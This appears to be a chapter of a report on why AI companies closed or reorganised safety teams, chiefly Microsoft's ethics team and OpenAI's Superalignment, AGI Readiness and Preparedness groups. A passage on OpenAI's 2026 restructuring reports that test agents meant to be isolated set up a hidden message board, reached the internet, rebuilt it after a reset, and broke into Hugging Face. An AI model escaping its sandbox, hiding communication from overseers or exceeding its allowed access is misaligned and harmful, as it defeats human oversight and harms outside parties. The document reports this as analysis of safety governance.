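Microsoft probably kept the Office partly because its procedures are compulsory. Product teams must go through its approval process for high-risk systems, so Microsoft needs people to run it. Advice is easier to do without, since a product can be released on time even if its designers haven't played Judgment Call. The red team also gives engineers a list of specific failures they can act on, whereas the ethics team's marketplace for artists would have required Microsoft to build a new business.

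Customers are another likely reason. Nearly 30% of the Sensitive Uses cases in the latest year were systems built for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were in healthcare and life sciences. These customers want evidence that a system is safe before they use it. Microsoft argued in 2025 that trustworthy AI is "good for business", citing a survey in which over 30% of respondents called the lack of governance and risk management tools the main barrier to adopting AI. Microsoft sells such tools, so it has an interest in that finding, but this is still how the company justifies the expense. Crampton spent seven years helping highly regulated customers in Australia and New Zealand move to Microsoft's cloud, according to ChIPs' *Natasha Crampton*.

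The need to comply with laws explains the Office's later growth better than its survival in 2023. The Office now advises teams on legal requirements, and Microsoft analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws while rewriting its AI rules for the 2026 report. But the first obligations under the European Union's AI Act did not apply until February 2025, almost two years after the ethics team closed. Microsoft may have kept a legally trained group because it expected such laws.

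Executive backing is harder to assess. Crampton reports to Smith, who chairs the company's Responsible AI Council with Scott. The ethics team sat inside the AI organisation, where Montgomery, who was under orders to move quickly, made the cuts. The team may also have lost a sponsor, since GeekWire included Mira Lane, a partner director for Ethics and Society, in a report on job moves. But Scott's general support for responsible AI did not protect the team. He helped lead the council, yet Montgomery named him as one of the two executives pressing for speed.

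Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, told Meyer that Microsoft's ethics work was probably not stable in the long term without the extra team at the centre. The formal programme has lasted so far and has taken up some of the closed team's concerns. By 2026 Microsoft had a policy on sensitive interactions that required its AI systems to avoid human-like behaviour and help users avoid emotional entanglement. The ethics and society team had recorded similar dangers in the Bing chatbot shortly before Microsoft closed the team.

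## Why did OpenAI's Superalignment team last less than a year?

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 and closed it in May 2024. The team had advantages that Microsoft's ethics and society team lacked. One of OpenAI's founders led it, its work was technical research, and the company had publicly promised it a large amount of compute.

### The plan

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They set out their plan in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than AGI, could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction, and that nobody knew how to control it.

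The main method for aligning chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they rate highly. This works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. The Superalignment team's paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a future model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. People could not reliably judge whether the code was safe to run, or even whether it did what the user asked for.

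Sutskever and Leike wanted AI to do much of this work. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as able as a human one, and run it on vast amounts of compute to align more powerful systems. To train it, they would use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems. They would then check it with automated searches for bad behaviour and signs of trouble in its internal workings. Finally, they would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether their methods could detect the misalignment.

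The Superalignment team gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems and admitted that it might fail. Most of OpenAI's previous alignment team joined it, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Other staff would keep working on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT.

OpenAI also said it would share the results broadly and help make other companies' models safe. It was therefore promising to fund the kind of knowledge that Arrow expected private firms to neglect.

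### An experiment with a weak teacher

Nobody could test human supervision of a superintelligence in 2023, so the team looked for a similar problem it could test. In the experiment Burns and colleagues published that December, a small AI model stood in for the human supervisor and a large one for the superintelligence.

The researchers first trained the small model on a task, using correct answers, and had it label new examples. Some of its labels were wrong. They then trained the large model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers, which showed how well it could do with perfect teaching. Their measure was the share of the gap between the small model and this ceiling that the large model closed despite its poor teacher:

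share of gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, would recover none of it. Burns and colleagues hoped the student would do better because a large model has already learned a lot before anyone teaches it the task. The weak teacher may only need to draw out that knowledge.

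The students nearly always beat their teachers. On a set of 22 language tasks, on subjects such as ethics and common sense, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was about as capable as the much older GPT-2. When the researchers changed the training to reward GPT-4 for keeping its own answers where they differed from the teacher's, it recovered nearly 80% of the gap. In chess puzzles, students learned little from very weak teachers, but did better when the researchers put models of intermediate size between them, each teaching the next.

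The results were much worse on the task closest to OpenAI's business, predicting which of several ChatGPT answers people would prefer. The basic method usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on this task. OpenAI uses such predictions to train ChatGPT. Burns and colleagues thought better versions could make current models easier to align, but did not yet recommend using any of their methods in practice. They concluded that ordinary human feedback would probably not be enough for superhuman models.

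"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" warned that a small model supervising GPT-4 was an imperfect comparison for humans supervising a superintelligence. A future model may imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated the small model's. GPT-4 had also learned from text in which people performed similar tasks well, whereas a superhuman model would have no superhuman examples to learn from.

Other companies could build on the work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) used the same measure to test whether AI agents could do alignment research. Two human researchers spent a week on the problem and recovered 23% of the gap between two small models. Nine copies of Claude then worked on it for five more days and reached 97%, for about $18,000. The agents' best method made no significant difference when Anthropic tried it on one of its commercial models. Still, the agents were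 an early version of the automated researcher that Sutskever and Leike had wanted to build, and a competitor built them two years after OpenAI closed their team.

### What did 20% mean?

OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. The words "to date" limited the pledge to compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company was growing fast. The South China Morning Post, however, reported that the project would take up a fifth of the company's compute.

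Suppose OpenAI had secured enough compute by then to run 100 identical machines, and that its fleet doubled every year. On a generous reading of the pledge, the team could use 20 machines for all four years. On a less generous reading, the team would get a fixed total equal to 20 machines running for one year, which OpenAI could spread over the four years as it liked. The table shows the team's share of the whole fleet in each case.

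| Year | Fleet | 20 units every year | 5 units every year | 2 units a year, then 14 in the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 2% |
| 2 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% | 1% |
| 3 | 400 | 5% | 1.25% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% | 1.75% |

Over the whole period the fleet provides 1,500 units. The team gets 80 of them, about 5%, on the generous reading and 20, a little over 1%, on the less generous one. OpenAI's computing power actually grew faster than this. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that it grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, 20 units would shrink from 20% of the fleet to 5% in the second year and 0.3% in the fourth.

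The team did not know which reading applied. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quoted a source who said OpenAI had never set a clear way to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. It was also unclear whether other teams' compute counted towards the total, because OpenAI had called the Superalignment team its main bet but said it expected "many teams to contribute".

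OpenAI could easily fail to keep a promise this vague without anyone deciding to break it. The company set its compute budgets every quarter, and in any quarter an executive could give the chips to a more urgent project and tell the safety team that its share would come later. If most of the compute could arrive in the final year, nobody could prove before the middle of 2027 that OpenAI had failed to deliver. If OpenAI had promised a set number of hours per quarter on chips of a specified quality, the team could have pointed to a shortfall within three months.

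### What the team received

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Researchers at OpenAI could ask for extra compute between quarterly budgets, but executives routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. One source said the lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

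Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported the size of the shortfall in an April 2026 New Yorker article, which thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it actually had between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed the company was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

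Kahn's sources compared the team's compute with what OpenAI had in July 2023, while the 1–2% in the other report seems to be a share of what the company had while the team existed. If OpenAI's compute had tripled by the time the team closed, 2% of it would have equalled 6% of the July 2023 amount. That is less than a third of the pledge on its generous reading, but slightly more than the 5 units a year in the table, so OpenAI could have argued that it was on schedule.

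According to Farrow and Marantz, when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If that is accurate, at least one senior executive understood the pledge to mean far more than the team was getting. OpenAI still benefited from making the pledge, which Leike called "a pretty effective retention tool".

Nearly all of this evidence is anonymous, and some of the same people may have spoken to both publications, so the reports may not be independent. Former members of a closed team may also resent the company. But some of Kahn's sources spoke despite fearing that they would lose their jobs or their shares in OpenAI. Leike also complained publicly about compute.

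### The board crisis

On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the firing and told Altman about it.

Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He was testifying in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another OpenAI co-founder, brought over the company's conversion to a for-profit business. Sutskever said he had collected evidence for the board of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman.

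Safety was probably only part of the board's dispute with Altman. Fortune (2023) reported that Sutskever had clashed with him over how quickly to commercialise AI and how to reduce its potential harm. But Helen Toner, another former board member, testified that there was no single cause, and cited Altman's lack of candour and his resistance to the board's oversight (Fortune, 2026). Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not been trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The judge dismissed Musk's claims, which concerned the company's conversion, not whether the board had been right to fire Altman.

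OpenAI's staff rebelled against the firing. By 20 November Sutskever had publicly said he deeply regretted his part in it (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). He signed a letter supporting Altman's return, and later testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman got his job back and Sutskever left the board.

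Sutskever formally remained an employee for another six months, but he never came back to work. According to some reports, he led Superalignment remotely. Kahn's sources denied this and said Sutskever had no access to the team's work after late November.

### Resignations and closure

In mid-May 2024 Sutskever announced that he was leaving and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". On 17 May Leike explained his own resignation in a series of posts on X that were much more critical. "Safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," he wrote. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). For months his team had been "sailing against the wind", and had sometimes struggled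 to get compute.

OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was closing the team and would reassign them within the company.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike on X the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). They thanked him and listed what OpenAI had already done for safety, including its work to release GPT-4 safely. They said the company needed "a very tight feedback loop" and "rigorous testing", and was willing to delay a release if a model was not safe enough. Their reply, printed in full in Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*, does not mention the 20% pledge or answer Leike's complaint about compute. Later that month OpenAI announced a new safety committee.

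### Compute, a lost sponsor or a dispute over method?

Competition for compute best explains why the team got so little of it. OpenAI needed the same chips to train its next models and serve its customers. Its revenue grew from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024, while its computing capacity tripled, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster*. The chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, believes that more compute would have brought still faster growth. If she is right, every chip OpenAI gave to Superalignment reduced its revenue or delayed its next model. The team's research offered little in return in the short run, since its main experiment had worked worst on the task most important for ChatGPT.

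But a shortage of compute does not explain why OpenAI closed the team. The team used 1% or 2% of the company's compute, mostly on old chips, so it was not much of a burden, and OpenAI planned to keep the team's staff.

Losing Sutskever's support made the team's position worse. Kahn's sources said he was the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute, and five of them said access got worse after the board crisis. The sixth disagreed and said the team had been short of compute from the start. The two accounts are compatible if a team that was already short of compute then got even less. But if the sixth source is right, OpenAI was failing to deliver the promised compute even when Sutskever, the team's co-leader, was chief scientist and sat on the board. In that case, his support wasn't enough to secure the compute, and his loss of power can't have been the original cause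 of the shortage.

The team continued for six months without Sutskever. OpenAI closed it only after Leike resigned too, which suggests that Leike's departure determined the timing. But OpenAI could have appointed a new leader, so the resignations alone did not force it to disband the team.

Sutskever's reasons for leaving don't settle why the team ended so soon. His friendly farewell is weak evidence that he was satisfied, because under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, former employees who criticised the company risked losing their shares. Altman said that he had not known about this provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it. In an October 2025 deposition, reported by CTech, Sutskever said he had "a big new vision" that seemed more suitable for a new company. By then he had founded Safe Superintelligence.

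A disagreement over research method might explain why OpenAI did not keep the team together. Kahn took Altman and Brockman's reply to mean that the company would emphasize testing models under development much more than theoretical ways to make future models safe. That would be reasonable. Nobody knows what a superintelligence will be like, so research on controlling one may turn out to be useless, whereas tests of a current model can reveal faults that engineers can fix before release.

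However, the contrast does not fit the team very well. Superalignment's main published experiment tested real models, including GPT-4, and Burns and colleagues presented it as a way to make empirical progress on a problem that others had studied mostly in theory. The team's original plan also included scalable oversight, or supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to judge, which Altman and Brockman said OpenAI still needed to solve. The difference was probably over how much to spend on future systems rather than the next product, which is hard to separate from the competition for compute. Altman and Brockman also gave their explanation after the closure, in reply to public criticism, and no source describes an earlier dispute between the team and its managers about methods.

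The team most likely ended so soon because OpenAI's leaders never gave it the priority that the pledge had implied. Murati's reported remark supports this, as does the source who said the shortage had existed from the start. Sutskever's loss of influence then left the team with nobody who could demand more, and Leike gave up after months of trying. By the time he left, OpenAI had little reason to keep a separate team for a project it had never properly funded.

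## What happened to OpenAI's other safety teams?

Five months after closing Superalignment, OpenAI closed AGI Readiness, a policy team whose leader had just resigned. It later broke up Mission Alignment, which had taken over some of AGI Readiness's projects, and put the company's remaining safety teams under the head of research. People still dispute what happened to Preparedness, the team that tested models for catastrophic risks.

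### AGI Readiness

Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, advised OpenAI's executives and board on whether the company and the rest of the world were ready to handle increasingly powerful AI, including how governments should regulate OpenAI. He had previously led the Policy Research team. By his account, the two teams started OpenAI's programme of inviting outsiders to attack its models and find their weaknesses, and pushed forward its first system cards, which are reports on a model's risks that a company publishes when it releases the model.

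Brundage left in October 2024 after more than six years. He gave three reasons in an essay, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, and said he couldn't tell which was most important. First, he wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent that its review of publications made it hard for him to publish on everything he thought important. He considered some limits reasonable and had helped write the company's rules, but they had become too restrictive for him. Second, he wanted to be independent, because he thought people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. Third, he had already told OpenAI's leaders what they needed to do, and he thought he could do more for the world's readiness from outside.

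Fortune (2024) noted that research had caused trouble at OpenAI before, when Altman criticised Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a safety paper implicitly critical of the company. Brundage's complaint was milder. He described a general burden of review and did not accuse anyone of suppressing a particular finding.

Brundage's essay also announced the end of the AGI Readiness team but gave no reason. The team's economic research group, which Pamela Mishkin had led, moved to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. The other staff went to various teams, and Brundage was arranging to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment.

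His colleague Rosie Campbell left soon afterwards. She had worked on tests for dangerous abilities, rules for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and whether digital systems could be sentient. In a farewell message to colleagues, she said she was glad OpenAI had supported "slightly weird" policy research that others neglected, but she no longer saw a place for herself doing it there.

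Campbell repeated the point in May 2026 as a witness for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, she said the company had let the team's members look for other jobs there, but she found none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do. She also testified that OpenAI had been "very research-focused" when she joined in 2021 and had since become more like a product company, according to NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*.

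Musk's lawyers had called Campbell as a witness, but under cross-examination she agreed that building AGI takes a lot of money. TokenFeed's *OpenAI's safety record goes on trial courtesy of its rivals* reports that she also guessed that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI. She is unlikely to have shaped her account of the job search to suit the lawsuit, because she wrote her farewell message long before the trial.

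Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, gave OpenAI's side. He testified that about 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety and that other teams were doing some of the research that Superalignment and AGI Readiness had done, according to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, an entry in a live blog of the trial. His testimony is compatible with Campbell's, since he said only that some of the research continued, and her subjects may have been among those that OpenAI dropped.

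### Mission Alignment

Mission Alignment was a month old when AGI Readiness closed. Altman had announced the new team on 25 September 2024, the day Mira Murati said she was leaving, and chosen Joshua Achiam to lead it.

Sources differ on what the mission alignment team did. Platformer reported that it existed to promote OpenAI's mission, which sounds like advocacy and education. OpenAI's own description, quoted in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026), was that the team ensured AI systems were "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", which sounds like technical alignment research. Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left* described the team as Superalignment's successor, but the projects Brundage was handing over came from a policy team, which fits Platformer's description better.

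OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment by February 2026, after about 16 months, and confirmed that it had given the members other roles. Any project that had moved there from AGI Readiness had therefore lost its team twice in less than a year and a half. Achiam became "chief futurist" and resigned five months later.

### Preparedness and its changing leaders

Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set up OpenAI's Preparedness team in 2023 to test models before their release, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered cyberattacks, persuasion, AI systems acting on their own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

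In July 2024 OpenAI moved Mądry to research on AI reasoning. A former senior employee told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any power. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the job in spring 2025 to work on healthcare applications as a self-described intern. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness, and Altman said the appointment would help him sleep better.

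When Candela's move became public in April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work, including those working on evaluations and safeguards. A staff committee called the Safety Advisory Group, led by Sandhini Agarwal, had taken over governance, including decisions about which safeguards a model needed. OpenAI gave this account more than a year before anyone reported that the Preparedness team had closed, but Kolter still listed it as a separate team in his May 2026 testimony.

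### Safety moves under research

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under the research organisation. In a memo obtained by Maxwell Zeff of Wired, the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, the head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems since 2024, resigned after the reorganisation, and Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research leader.

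Chen's explanation was that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He told Zeff that safety staff needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Gizmodo found no direct evidence that this was an excuse to cut safety procedures and release products faster.

An incident that OpenAI discovered soon afterward gives Chen's argument some support. During training and cybersecurity tests that spring and summer, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated used one of OpenAI's servers to leave one another messages and reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this in late May. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who responded to a security problem on 5 July did not know that the agents had built a message board. They rebuilt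 the server, and the tests resumed. Within days the agents had found a new way to communicate and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI did not connect its models to the break-in until 20 July, ten days after Zeff's report, so Chen could not have had it in mind. But the break-in shows that a warning could fail to reach the people who needed it while safety and research were still separate organisations. Closer contact between safety, research and security staff might have helped, as might a single team responsible for knowing about every serious risk.

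Putting safety under research also creates a conflict of interest, since Glaese now has to weigh safety objections against the progress of research she also oversees. Her background in alignment may make her more sympathetic to those objections. Still, Microsoft's ethics and society team had also reported to an executive responsible for building AI, and he cut the team when the company wanted to move faster.

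### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

OpenAI denies the *Financial Times* report that it disbanded Preparedness in July, but neither side disputes that different people now lead the work on each subject. There is also little doubt that Scandinaro stopped leading Preparedness and went to study the implications of self-improving AI, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team*.

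The two sides disagree about how much else changed. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for repeating the claim and said it understood that only the leader had changed. TNW added OpenAI's denial to its story but noted that the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. He seemed to be describing more than a change of leader, but he may have been talking about the whole move of safety into research, which nobody disputes.

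In its denial, OpenAI did not name a new head of Preparedness. If there isn't one, the most junior person responsible for all the catastrophic risks together is Jain, who also oversees other safety work. Losing the person whose only job was to consider those risks as a whole would be a real change, even if the team still exists and every tester kept the same job.

The *Financial Times* linked the change to OpenAI's preparations to sell shares to the public. The company called it "streamlining", and Altman had told staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. OpenAI had just closed its video app, Sora. But nobody at Preparedness appears to have lost a job, so the company can't have saved much money. Streamlining could also mean fewer managers between the testers and the people who train the models, which is close to what Chen had said he wanted.

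The departures of safety leaders that summer are weak evidence that OpenAI was singling out safety. Agarwal left in July, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year in the job. But the chief revenue officer, a former chief operating officer, and Altman's deputy also left or stepped back around the same time, according to Axios's *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). One source told Axios that the underperforming leaders should have been removed sooner.

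### The firings of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI did not close a team in this case.

OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. METR and another organisation, Redwood Research, published their own report on the agents' behaviour in August. Korbak said OpenAI had told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but had given him no details. He added that talking to METR was his job (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

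The three denied wrongdoing in an open letter on 8 October to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also warned that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak as freely as before. Balesni wrote separately that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above the company's short-term interests.

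OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what they had shared or which policies they had broken, so nobody outside the company could check the accusation.

A company that invites outside investigators has to show them confidential material, and it can reasonably set rules about what they see. Employees can break those rules with good intentions. But if employees doing this work can't tell where the limits are, they are safest telling the investigators as little as possible, which would defeat the purpose of inviting them. OpenAI let METR publish a report on one of its worst failures, so it was not trying to avoid outside scrutiny altogether. It may have wanted to control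 how its staff took part, much as Google had wanted to control what its ethics researchers published.

### Which work found a new home?

Economic research and model testing survived the reorganisations better than open-ended policy research did. The economic researchers stayed together and moved under a senior executive. Testing continued under three successive heads of Preparedness and then under separate leaders for each subject. OpenAI split up the staff on AGI Readiness's policy projects and moved some of the projects to Mission Alignment, a team it later disbanded too.

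Model tests are directly useful to a company that releases models often, because its executives need to know whether a model is too dangerous to release. Legal duty and reputation are also reasons to keep the tests, so their survival fits several motives. Their survival also doesn't show that OpenAI tested as thoroughly as before. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. A spokesperson told Obsolete that this kind of description was not very fair and that OpenAI's safety practices were still rigorous.

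Economic research does less to help release a product, but it can help OpenAI answer politicians and customers who ask what AI will do to jobs. The economic research group also had a sponsor in Chatterji, whose appointment gave it a place to move to within the company, whereas the policy researchers had just lost their leader. Economists can also embarrass an AI company by predicting large job losses, so the group's survival does not show that OpenAI would only pay for research that suits it.

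Policy research like Brundage's had the weakest commercial case. Much of its benefit went to governments and the public, as with the basic research that Nelson and Arrow expected firms to neglect, and one of its questions was how to regulate OpenAI itself. A company that funded research to improve its products or meet legal duties would have little reason to keep it. A company that cared mainly about its reputation might value the papers but would want to review them before publication, a constraint Brundage wanted to escape.

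Brundage thought that policy research, more often than safety and security work, was better done outside companies, and he planned to do it at a nonprofit. OpenAI may also have lost some of this research, then, because the people who did it preferred to work elsewhere. That explains Brundage's departure better than Campbell's, because she looked for a way to continue inside the company and did not find one.

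## Did the work stop when the teams were closed?

A company can close a safety team and truthfully say that the work continues, because a team has four things that can end separately: its name, staff, research agenda and power to delay a product. Google kept the name Ethical AI after both of the team's leaders had gone. Microsoft dropped the name of its ethics and society team after moving most of the staff to other groups. Outsiders need different evidence to tell whether each of the four was lost.

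| What may continue | How to measure it | What outsiders can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Organisation charts and company statements | Most of it, although OpenAI disputes the reported end of Preparedness |
| Staff | Where each member works a year later | Resignations and an occasional headcount |
| Research agenda | Papers on the team's subjects, and the compute behind them | Papers, but almost never compute |
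| Power to delay a product | A record of launch decisions, with who objected and what changed | Very little, unless the company announces a delay |

### How many safety researchers left OpenAI?

The best-known figure comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), published that August, reports his estimate that the company had lost nearly half of its AGI safety staff, which fell from about 30 people to about 16.

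Kokotajlo had left four months earlier, so he was probably relying on memory and on friends who still worked there. But his figure is plausible, because Goldman's article and an earlier report by Fortune (2024) together name 13 people who left that year, close to the 14 departures his estimate implies. OpenAI told Goldman it was proud of its safety record, and she reported no competing figure from the company.

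The estimate does not show that closing Superalignment drove people out. At least three of the 13 left before the closure: Kokotajlo himself, William Saunders, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI reportedly fired for leaking information. Kokotajlo described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up", but he could not speak for all of them. His figure of 16 includes only people concerned with future AGI, so it is not comparable with the roughly 200 people whom Zico Kolter, in his 2026 testimony, counted as working on safety of any kind.

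### Where the research went

By August 2024, at least seven of the 12 people who wrote "Weak-to-Strong Generalization", Superalignment's main experiment, had left OpenAI. Leike went to Anthropic where, according to Data Phoenix, he was to lead a team working on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research. All three had been part of Superalignment's plan. Anthropic's 2026 experiment with automated researchers used the measure of success his old team had devised. The research agenda thus continued after the team closed, partly at a competitor. OpenAI lost people who knew the subject well, though the public may have lost little.

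Some of the work continued at OpenAI. Kokotajlo told Goldman that several former colleagues had moved to other teams there where they could do similar research. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it was "continuing to invest aggressively in alignment research". It said it was training models to be more honest about their actions and limitations, trying to stop them from earning high scores in training without doing the task properly, and applying its main alignment methods at more stages of training. This work concerned OpenAI's next models, whereas Superalignment had been preparing for AI far beyond human ability, though that difference matters less as the next model becomes more dangerous.

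Counting papers is a more systematic way to follow a research agenda. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 technical safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about improving human feedback, the field the weak-to-strong experiment belongs to, and 19 were about understanding a model's internal workings. None dealt with risks from AI systems interacting with one another. The count ends about two months after Superalignment closed, so it can't show what the closure changed, but it can serve as a baseline for later counts.

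*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a broader definition and covered papers up to March 2025. It used a language model to sort 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while ethics and bias in generative AI now got attention "only" from academics. This fits what happened to the teams at Google and Microsoft.

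"Only" may be too strong, because the charts in "Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research" leave out small numbers of papers. The search also covered only generative AI, so it would probably have missed the Ethical AI team's study of self-driving cars. Commercial pressure doesn't fully explain the gaps in the research either, because universities also published little on high-risk subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance. These subjects made up 6% of the universities' generative AI papers and 4% of the companies'.

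A fall in publications also doesn't prove that a company is doing less research. Strauss and colleagues saw signs of a general decline in publications between 2023 and 2024, steepest at Google DeepMind, and noted that the lab might be withholding results for competitive reasons. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish about AGI risks. Compute would be a better measure of a company's priorities, because giving it to one project means taking it from another. But outsiders know roughly how much Superalignment received only because people familiar with its work told reporters.

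### The August 2026 slowdown

A team's power to delay a product is the hardest of the four to observe. OpenAI provided a rare example about a week after it reportedly split up Preparedness.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for cyber abilities in the company's Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI said it was pausing all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said this could be the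 first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed more delays. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Mia Glaese, who oversees research and safety, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal" (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*). OpenAI later decided to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools, and acknowledged that this would also hinder some legitimate work on defending computer systems (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*).

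So somebody at OpenAI could still delay a model, at considerable cost to the company, but that person may not have been on the safety staff. TNW pointed out that OpenAI had not said who made the decision. If it was Altman or another senior executive, the slowdown is weak evidence that safety staff can stop a launch that executives want. OpenAI had another reason to pause, because its agents had just broken into Hugging Face and it needed to secure its research systems. A delay that safety staff requested without such an incident would be stronger evidence of their power.

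The slowdown also doesn't show that changing Preparedness was harmless. The people who test models apparently kept their jobs, and they were applying a framework that OpenAI first published in December 2023. A written rule can outlast the team that enforces it if somebody still runs the tests and the company doesn't weaken the rule. In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back its promise to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control, as Axios noted. OpenAI was planning changes to its own framework when it announced the delays.

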